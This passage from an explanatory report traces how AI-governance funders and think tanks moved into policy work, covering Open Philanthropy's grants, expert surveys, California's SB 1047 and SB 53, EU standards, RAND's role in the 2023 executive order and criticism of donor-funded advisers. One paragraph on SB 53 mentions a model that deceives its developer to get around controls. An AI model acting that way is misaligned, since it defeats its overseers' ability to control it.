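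| Incident reporting | Tell regulators about harms and near misses, often in confidence |
| Clearer liability | Give developers a financial reason to prevent harm |
| Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Provide an off switch for emergencies |

Muehlhauser put the ideas in no particular order, but about half of them are parts of a single system for supervising large training runs. Licensing needs chip tracking, because a developer could escape a model licence by training on chips that the government didn't know about. Security rules would be hard to apply without a licence to attach them to. The list covers remote access because outsiders can query a large model many times and use the answers to train a smaller model that performs almost as well.

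He hedged nearly every claim in the post. He said the opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that further analysis might easily change them. None of the policies had been scrutinized enough, and any of them might do more harm than good even if his view of the overall situation was right. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to implement, though experts had begun drafting most of them. He explained little of his reasoning and said the post shouldn't convince anyone. He also disclosed that he sat, without pay or shares, on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies that a licensing scheme would have covered.

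He was still unsure whether some of the policies he left out would do good or harm. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner, but said more analysis could change his mind again. He doubted that a national computing service for researchers would help, because it would let more people train dangerously large models. He had not prioritised rules that would slow AI without any other safety benefit, such as limits on training with copyrighted text, because he cared more about being able to slow development during a later and more dangerous period. He thought global regulation was necessary but had seen no feasible and effective proposal for it. He expected that the United States would have to act first and persuade others to follow.

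Even the idea of funding safety research came with a warning that, if the government defined eligible research too loosely, the money could speed up AI capabilities more than the methods for controlling them.

Muehlhauser gave two reasons for going further than before. Many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. He also thought ambitious regulation was justified, although he believed the United States generally regulated too much, because about half of the specialists who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance that their own technology would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Neither reason shows that any particular policy would work. He probably now needed less certainty before he would name a goal, because officials were going to choose policies with or without his suggestions.

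He ended by asking readers to fill in a form if they could offer skills, contacts or money for developing or advocating the ideas. He headed a programme at a funder, and two years earlier he had advised newcomers to build up credentials for later.

### What specialists thought in late 2022

A second explanation for the change is that specialists had come to agree on more than Muehlhauser found in 2021. The best evidence is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned to increase strategic clarity, meaning enough understanding to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. In October and November 2022 the researchers sent it to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term perspective, and 107 (47 per cent) responded. Aird, a co-author, thought respondents had spent several hours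 each on it.

The survey listed 53 possible goals. For each one, respondents rated how worried or excited they would be, on a scale from −3 to 3, if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on that goal for at least five years. The ratings therefore apply to a goal pursued by a fairly careful funder, not to the goal in the abstract. Aird pointed out that the same respondents might expect others to do a lot of harm in pursuing the same goal.

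As Aird reported in the Hear This Idea interview, the goals with the most support included:

- better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world
- more government spending on security features in AI chips
- a stronger belief among staff of leading AI companies that very advanced AI could be extremely dangerous
- better coordination among those companies
- a lower chance of war between great powers

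Several ideas ranked somewhat lower, but still in roughly the top fifteen: public funding for several kinds of safety research, more caution about publishing AI results, clearer liability for AI providers and a better database of AI incidents. As the survey team had expected, respondents tended to dislike the idea of governments spending more on general AI research and development.

Much of this matches Muehlhauser's list, which cites the survey in a footnote. Both include chip security, cluster monitoring, liability, safety research and cooperation between companies. Nearly all the responses arrived before ChatGPT's release, so the public attention that followed cannot have produced the agreement. The funder had a short list of goals from strategy research, or at least from a systematic collection of strategists' opinions, before politicians began asking for one.

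The agreement had limits, and respondents thought even the popular goals carried significant risks. They also rated how likely further research or debate was to change their answers, and the average was about the middle of the scale. The typical spread in excitement scores between respondents (the standard deviation) was 1.3 points, slightly more than the gap between "a little excited" and "moderately excited". Aird took this as a sign of a fair amount of consensus on the prompts, but said that in his general experience people in the field disagreed quite a lot.

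Survey respondents disagreed most about overall strategy. The survey asked each for a "theory of victory", a broad plan for reaching a good outcome. Aird described five common ones: an international regime to monitor and enforce limits on dangerous AI, a similar regime under American leadership, voluntary restraint by the leading companies, a single company that builds a safe and powerful system and uses it to reduce the danger, and a mixture of partial defences with no master plan. Respondents weighted these very differently, and a policy can help one while damaging another. The American chip controls of October 2022 strengthened the position of a US-led coalition but increased tension with China, whose cooperation an international regime would need. Raising governments' awareness of AI risk might likewise lead them to impose rigid rules while companies were still working out good practices.

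The researchers did not ask people to rate the 53 goals separately under each theory, so an average score can combine ratings based on opposite assumptions about where a policy leads. They also chose their sample from people already concerned about extreme risks from AI, many of whom probably worked for groups that Open Philanthropy funded. The survey measured opinion within a small community and did not test whether its favoured policies would work.

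The survey team deliberately left out most goals concerned with field-building and forecasting. Aird gave "more research on what the future of AI will be like" as an example of an omitted goal. Respondents therefore could not say whether they preferred, for example, chip monitoring to another three years of strategy research, so the survey does not address the central question of this dispute. When the researchers asked for further suggestions, several respondents did write in scenario exercises and forecasting of AI's effects.

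Other specialists agreed more readily on what AI companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that developers of very advanced AI might adopt, such as assessing risks before releasing a model or letting outsiders audit it. Majorities supported every practice but one. Someone could support these practices and still doubt that a law or a $25 million programme would bring them about.

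*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) announced Rethink Priorities' survey results in March, but readers had to request access to the summary. In July, Aird, who had posted as "MichaelA", opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his view of the balance of risks and benefits and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual permissions. In a comment on the post, a team member regretted that the survey had come before ChatGPT and later events, which had opened "various policy windows" and would make some of the survey's omissions look odd.

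### Rethink Priorities' team becomes a policy institute

Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team had about eight people in the first half of 2023, and Aird described their work as already moving towards policy. One researcher, Ben Cottier, had studied how quickly advances in large language models spread from one developer to others. This was strategy research, since the speed of that spread affects how many organisations a policy must cover. Other team members were looking at the effects of US export controls on China and at safety measures that companies might realistically adopt soon.

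The team was also building a database of concrete proposals for reducing catastrophic risk. According to Rethink Priorities, it focused on ideas that the United States might feasibly and usefully adopt within about five to ten years. Aird found it strange that nobody had done this before, and attributed this to the size of the field. In 2021 a commenter on Muehlhauser's post had asked where such lists were.

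Later in 2023 the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes a think tank that bases concrete recommendations on strategic considerations. IAPS planned to continue deep research on its own agenda and also write quick briefings for decision-makers' immediate needs. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who had led the old team with Aird, later took charge of compute policy with what IAPS called "an increasing focus on policy engagement". IAPS says that its parent, Rethink Priorities, still runs its operations and that IAPS staff answer to Rethink Priorities' board.

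Open Philanthropy paid for much of the growth. Its *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support* records $2,916,898 for salaries, other running costs and researcher development. Another $828,049 followed in April 2024, according to its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024*. A much larger grant of $11,510,081 over two years came in 2025, according to *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a page in Longterm Wiki's online grant database. Jaan Tallinn gave $572,000 the same year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $300,000 as part of a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record.

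These grants are better evidence that donors approved of the change than that they caused it. The recorded grants to IAPS began in January 2024, after the institute had opened. In mid-2023, Aird's interviewers, who were advertising a vacancy on his team, said that decision-makers at important institutions already wanted the team's work on computing power, and that there were or soon would be opportunities for such policy. By then Open Philanthropy was an established client that had commissioned the survey, so staff would have known what it valued. Officials and the funder wanted similar work, and the grants were for general support, so IAPS could decide how to divide the money between research and briefings.

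### From legal priorities to AI law

In 2021, the legal scholars who founded the Legal Priorities Project published a research agenda on how law could protect future generations. It covered AI alongside biological risks and the design of political institutions. By early 2024, the organisation had become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and focused only on AI.

One example of the new policy work is a LawAI memorandum on existing US legal powers. LawAI examined how much of a three-part scheme the government could carry out without a new law: tracking and licensing the hardware for frontier models, tracking and licensing the creation of those models, and licensing their distribution. Muehlhauser had proposed similar measures for all three parts. The memorandum covers the existing legal authorities, starting with the most useful.

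The first candidate was the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. It lets the president collect information from companies for national defence. It also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the president, which might provide part of the antitrust exemption on Muehlhauser's list. Export regulations and consumer protection law also looked promising, more so than the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law. The author concluded that existing powers could not support the full scheme, and that Congress should normally decide on something so large anyway.

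This is tactics research and policy development, in Sam Clarke's terms, and it does not address whether licensing frontier models would be good for the distant future. The events of 2023 created an obvious demand for a legal institute's work, because officials who wanted to supervise AI developers needed to know which statutes they could use. An agenda confined to AI also suited the donors who paid for most work on AI governance. The institute's publications do not show how much of its agenda was due to those donors and how much to officials' demand.

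### AI Impacts and the survey behind the argument

AI Impacts, a small group led by Katja Grace, continued to focus on research. It studied questions such as how suddenly past technologies had improved and when AI researchers expected machines to match human abilities. Open Philanthropy had supported it with modest grants since 2016.

The group's best-known product, a survey of machine-learning researchers, became part of the case for policy. In April 2023, Muehlhauser cited the 2022 survey, in which half of the respondents saw a reasonable chance of an "extremely bad" result from AI. Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale in late 2023. Just over two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction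 at 10 per cent or more.

The move towards policy did not end this kind of strategy research in 2023. Surveys may be unusually safe from funding cuts, since legislators can quote a percentage more easily than a theory of how AI will develop. A group that relies on small grants from a few sources can also gain or lose much of its income for reasons that have little to do with donors' views of research in general, such as the end of one project or the failure of one fund.

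### GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It stayed in the same building as the Future of Humanity Institute, its former parent. Allan Dafoe moved to DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel took over as director.

In 2020 Muehlhauser had cited the grants to GovAI as an example of funding foundational research. After becoming independent, GovAI planned to spend about two years experimenting with ways to be useful, and considered giving more policy advice. It formed its policy team in 2022. In 2023 several staff members, including Schuett and Anderljung, answered a White House request for views on national AI priorities. *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* covered the regulation of frontier models, the governance of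 computing power, and AI's effects on democracy. The staff members signed it as individuals, and GovAI took no position.

GovAI therefore started moving towards policy before 2023, and the reason it gave in 2022 was a gap in the field's knowledge. The events of 2023 enlarged the audience for work it had already decided to do.

GovAI probably left Oxford more because of university administration than because of any donor's preference for policy. In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the faculty, from raising money or hiring. GovAI became independent in 2021 and could do both.

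The Future of Humanity Institute remained inside the university. Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and its staff produced much of the early research on AI strategy. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its existence, wrote in its final report that the institute had put too little effort into university politics.

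The turn to policy did not cause the institute's closure, though the closure came in the middle of it and removed the best-known home of foundational research. Open Philanthropy had been one of the institute's main supporters, and the freeze began more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The freeze prevented the institute from raising new money for strategy research during its last three and a half years, however much donors wanted to fund it.

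## Drafting bills, contributing to standards and supporting agencies

Donors who turned to policy after 2022 mostly paid people to draft bills, help write technical standards or lend expertise to government agencies. Each activity follows its own procedure, which largely determines how much outsiders can change and whether anyone can later tell who made a given change. Among bills, California's SB 1047 left one of the fullest public records.

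### Who wrote SB 1047

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing or helping to write the text and campaigning for it, while a legislator introduces the bill and decides what goes in. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, became interested in AI risks through conversations at gatherings in the city. He published a bill that outlined his intentions and looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation.

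The three groups that did so were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that they had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's outline, and that Wiener went deeply into the details and made sure he agreed with the approach. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporters' account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the national organisation of one sponsor, Economic Security, with the bill's idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford to train large models.

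Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, described the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, as having drafted the bill "in all but name". This claim is stronger than Calvin's, but both attribute most of the technical drafting to people outside Wiener's office. Sponsors in Sacramento normally do this work. The disagreement is about how independent Wiener's judgement was, which cannot be determined from the draft.

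Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, and its total support had reached nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to the group, according to Pirate Wires. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate body formed in July 2023, had revenue of $718,870 and two employees that year, according to the non-profit database Cause IQ. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* lists $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, though the entry is flagged as needing attention. Encode has received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*.

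### Amendment and veto

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. As of June 2024, it mainly required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the protocols and accredited auditors. In their analysis of *SB 1047* (2024) for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislative staff called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the bill did not create a licensing scheme.

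Investors and trade associations opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was probably the loudest opponent. Anthropic stayed neutral and offered its support in return for a list of changes.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the many amendments Wiener made in August. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard American courts already apply in negligence cases, so a developer would have to show that it had behaved sensibly rather than vouch for the result. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Other changes made the bill stricter, such as requiring developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports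 instead of only sending them to the state.

Both houses passed the amended bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters found the first objection unconvincing because opponents had spent months demanding that small developers be left alone. They suspected that Newsom had listened to wealthy investors, including Ron Conway, one of his donors, but offered little evidence beyond the relationship.

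Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. AI governance donors had reasoned similarly before 2022. Newsom commissioned the research himself and chose three people to lead the expert group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had written publicly against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

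### What survived in SB 53

The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured public disclosure by developers, reporting of dangerous incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of models. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

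The table compares the June 2024 version of SB 1047, before Wiener's August amendments, with the final version of SB 53. The description of SB 53 comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write a safety protocol before training; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
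| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Not required |
| Large computing clusters | Operators must check who their customers are | Not required |
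| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labour; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, except for contractors |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

For a model that cost $200 million, excluding labour, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $20 million to $1 million. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard their methods must meet.

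Much of the narrowing came in the last weeks. Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Wiener removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns, even though the experts' report had stressed independent evaluation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the same report's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies with dangerous models, such as the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

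A late change to SB 53 kept the incident reporting scheme but removed much of the early warning of larger failures that would justify it. In the final bill, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the state will mostly hear about incidents after someone has been hurt.

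The longer deadline was not unavoidable either. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025 with a 72-hour limit.

Audits returned in two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The bills outline a framework for independent auditing of AI systems. Anyone who judged the sponsors' work a failure in 2024, based on SB 1047 alone, would have had to revise that judgment twice since.

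Campaigning for SB 53 also exposed Encode, a small organisation, to legal demands from OpenAI. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Calvin, who had moved to Encode, with a subpoena from the company. It demanded his communications with legislators about SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk and suspected that he was funding its critics. Its executive Jason Kwon wrote that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Calvin said that Musk had no involvement with Encode or the bill, and called the subpoena intimidation.

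### What American charities may spend on lobbying

The Center for AI Safety needed a separate Action Fund because US tax law limits lobbying by charities. An ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after the relevant section of the tax code, can receive tax-deductible gifts but may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Since nobody has defined "substantial" precisely, many charities choose an alternative test that sets the limit in dollars. The Internal Revenue Service applies a sliding scale to what the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, it works like this:

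| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |

The 5 per cent rate continues above $2 million until the allowance reaches its cap of $1 million, when the charity spends $17 million. Only a quarter of the allowance, or $62,500 in this example, may go to "grassroots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess and can lose its exempt status if it does so by a wide margin over several years.

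These sums are fairly large for such a small field. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $139,139 in total in 2023, just over half of what a $2 million charity could have spent on lobbying alone.

The legal definition of lobbying excludes much policy work. It covers attempts to influence legislation, so a charity can help an agency write a regulation or a president write an executive order without using any of its lobbying allowance. A charity can also publish "nonpartisan analysis" of a bill and conclude that legislators should pass it. The analysis must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view, the charity must not send it only to people on one side, and it must not directly urge readers to contact their legislators. Another exception lets a charity give technical advice when a legislative committee asks for it in writing. A think tank can therefore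 study licensing for AI developers, recommend it and testify about it at a committee's written request without legally lobbying.

Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a tighter rule. They effectively cannot lobby, and they pay a tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit, and they can fund a specific project up to the cost of its non-lobbying parts. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI legislation and expects to spend $60,000 of it on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $440,000.

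This gives foundations a legal reason to label grants "general support". They have other reasons too, such as unrestricted money being more useful to the recipient.

Groups organised under section 501(c)(4), including the Action Fund, can lobby without any such limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts, and foundations cannot earmark money for that lobbying. A rich individual willing to give up the deduction can pay for this lobbying directly, so people like Tallinn matter more to advocacy than to AI governance funding as a whole. This also explains why the Effective Altruism Forum post about these groups addressed individual donors. In that post, the Secure AI Project was still seeking money for 2026 and 2027, and particularly wanted more individuals to donate, in any amount, to show broad support.

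### How Europe writes its rules

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail for others to fill in. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared requirements like this in European, American and Chinese policy documents with what engineers could do. For many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and it was often unclear how far to trust those that did, so someone had to decide what developers must do to comply.

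European standards bodies are supposed to write the technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission sends them a formal request. Experts nominated by national standards bodies then negotiate a draft line by line in a joint committee known as JTC 21. The national bodies circulate the draft for comment and vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The AI standards missed their original deadline of April 2025.

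Anyone who can persuade a national body to nominate them can take part in writing standards, but the work is slow and usually unpaid, and the meetings are frequent. A large company can justify paying someone to do it full-time, because one sentence in a standard may determine how much the company must spend on testing. Academics and charity workers fit the meetings around teaching, management and fundraising. It also takes years to become senior enough to be invited to the more influential groups. Trade unions and consumer organisations have a formal right to participate, and the EU helps fund their participation, but they do not vote as national bodies do.

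Donors have been slow to correct the imbalance. They can see the impact of a widely read forecast much more easily than that of someone who spent two years persuading a committee to replace "should" with "shall". People well placed to do this work have struggled to find money for themselves or an assistant.

For general-purpose AI, the Commission used a faster procedure. Its AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice, which developers could sign to show they were complying with the Act until standards were ready. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text in four working groups. Nearly a thousand participants registered to submit written comments and attend meetings, including AI companies, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first draft appeared in November 2024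 and the final version in July 2025, after two more drafts.

Under this arrangement, being a chair or vice-chair was far more valuable than simply attending. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance of risks inside companies, so his employer, GovAI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had supported for years, had a staff member among the drafters. Anka Reuel, lead author of the study of missing technical tools, was also a vice-chair of that group, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

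Anderljung's influence on the text is hard to determine because the chairs published each draft under their joint responsibility and did not attribute sentences to anyone. In the final chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models are asked to set out in advance which risks they will accept and to report serious incidents within fixed periods. GovAI staff had recommended similar practices for years, but several AI companies had already adopted some of them voluntarily, and the Act itself required incident reports. Anderljung's appointment is good evidence that GovAI had access to the drafting, but only weak evidence that any given clause would have been different without it.

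Most of the leading American developers signed the code, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Fellows, secondments and requests for information

Government agencies also need staff who understand the technology, because without them an agency may impose a requirement it cannot enforce. Reuel and colleagues cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government when they were training very capable models. No technical method existed for checking whether a company that had reported nothing was training one.

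The Horizon Institute for Public Service was set up partly to supply such people. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became its first group of fellows. Horizon selects applicants, trains them and pays their salaries while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The host supervises the fellow's work, and host and fellow can agree to extend the placement by a year. Some fellows then move into permanent government jobs, including one hired full-time by the Senate Commerce Committee.

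Fellowships like this predate the interest in AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists in Congress, and TechCongress does the same for technologists. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also lets university and non-profit employees work for a federal agency on temporary secondment, and their home institution may keep paying their salary. An agency can thus bring in an expert it could not afford or could not hire quickly.

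An outside group can contribute without placing staff in an agency. An agency considering a policy may publish a request for information with a list of questions and a deadline, and anyone can reply. GovAI staff members replied to one from the White House in 2023. The agency does not have to answer the replies, but if it later proposes a binding regulation, it normally has to invite comments again and respond to the important ones. A charity can then compare its dated submission with the final rule and the agency's stated reasons, which makes this one of the easier kinds of influence to check.

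### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In 2022, Jason Matheny became president of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that has long advised the US government. He had previously founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money and then worked in the Biden White House. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion.

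On 19 April that year, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had served in the White House with Matheny, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, later said Alstott asked this because the proposal was not final. Muehlhauser had published his own list of ideas, which included licensing, two days before the email. Similar proposals were therefore circulating among people who knew each other, but it is unclear from the dates who had the idea first.

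Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had also helped to write the executive order. The disputed part was section 4, which required developers of very capable models to report on their training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story and RAND's reply that its job is to study important subjects and share what it learns. An AI researcher quoted by Politico said that helping officials to draft their own priorities would have been "technical assistance", but that being the first to recommend key provisions made RAND an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the researcher's comments.

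Senator Ted Cruz raised RAND's role in the order in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and argued that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. He also made the much broader accusation that the Biden administration wanted to control speech through AI rules, but RAND's drafting is not evidence of that.

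The core of the story is well supported, because RAND conceded it. Before the order was signed, Matheny acknowledged that RAND was helping the White House with it, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. An organisation accused of having too much influence has reason to play down its role, so RAND probably did at least as much as it admitted. It is unclear whether the White House would have imposed similar reporting duties anyway, since companies and legislators were already discussing them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so RAND's contribution was in force for less than 15 months.

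### The criticism of donor-funded advisers

In October 2023, two months before its RAND story, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Horizon and its main funder. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing scheme with another senator, had one too. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

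In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, criticized the network for drawing attention to speculative disasters and away from biased, unreliable or invasive systems already in use. Venkatasubramanian said Congress has little patience for technology and might act on AI only once. Raji also said a licensing regime would protect the largest companies, because few others could afford to comply.

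The second complaint was about conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or draft legislation that might benefit those funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from and suspected that Horizon's separate identity served to obscure that.

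Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. However, Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The document therefore does not show that Horizon screened people out, but applicants could easily have inferred that sharing the funder's interest would help them. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

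Hiday said that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, rejected the charge of financial motives and argued that licensing would burden rich companies most, since smaller ones would not build models dangerous enough to need a licence. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

In a fuller reply late in 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues working on AI spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves. They funded many organisations that disagreed with each other, sometimes backed opposite measures and in some cases doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all. Some grantees proposed rules that nearly every leading AI company opposed. He said most of the money had gone into training people and producing basic knowledge. He also thought his grantees should criticise AI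 companies more.

The fight over SB 1047 supports part of this. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Center for AI Safety's bill, which would be odd if the center had been acting for the big AI companies. Anthropic did win concessions from the sponsors, but it was asking for weaker rules, as companies commonly do. Raji's first complaint is harder to dismiss, because funding many people who disagree about the best response to catastrophic AI risk still puts more people in Washington who work on that risk.

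Muehlhauser also conceded that the diversity he described had a limit, because Good Ventures had told his organisation that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that he regularly recommended such work to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Critics on the forum where he wrote this doubted it, pointing out that potential founders were unlikely to prepare proposals for a donor they expected to refuse. Having their largest funder explain this limit was awkward for organisations that relied on being welcome in the offices of both parties.

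Cruz argued in letters to federal agencies that donors were using seconded staff to shape policy for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported his charge but added that former CSET staff in government had not necessarily taken their opinions from the think tank or its donors. Matheny, for example, had worried about AI and pandemics long before Open Philanthropy funded CSET. Donors tend to choose people who already agree with them, so shared opinions are weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind.

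### Influence and claims of credit

To show that funded work changed a text, an investigator needs a dated proposal, an earlier official draft without the proposed wording and a later one that contains it. It also helps a great deal if the official who made the change explains why. Few cases meet this standard, and even when the wording matches closely, the proposal may not have caused the change.

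For example, Anthropic asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed from SB 1047, the sponsors recorded the request, and the next version of the bill left the division out. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California also had a severe budget deficit, and that legislators had wanted to save the cost of a new regulator. Either Anthropic's influence or the deficit might have been enough to get the division removed.

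Neither the sponsors of SB 53 nor the expert group Newsom appointed deserves credit for the whole law. Legislative staff presented the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, which would leave the sponsors with little credit for its content. But incident reporting, whistleblower protection and published safety plans had all been in SB 1047 before Newsom appointed the group, so the sponsors can reasonably claim to have put these ideas before the legislature. The experts probably made them acceptable to Newsom, who had rejected them once.

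Weaker evidence is much more common. Cruz's six matching recommendations show only resemblance, and several of those ideas had many supporters in 2023. A letter of support shows that an organisation took a side. When a grantee's annual report mentions "informing" a law, it may mean that officials adopted a draft or that they held a meeting that had no effect. Grantees have an incentive to claim as much influence as they can because donors want results. Opponents exaggerate the same influence to make a bill look like the work of a billionaire. So when Pirate Wires says that a funded group wrote SB 1047 and the group's supporters proudly say much the same, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

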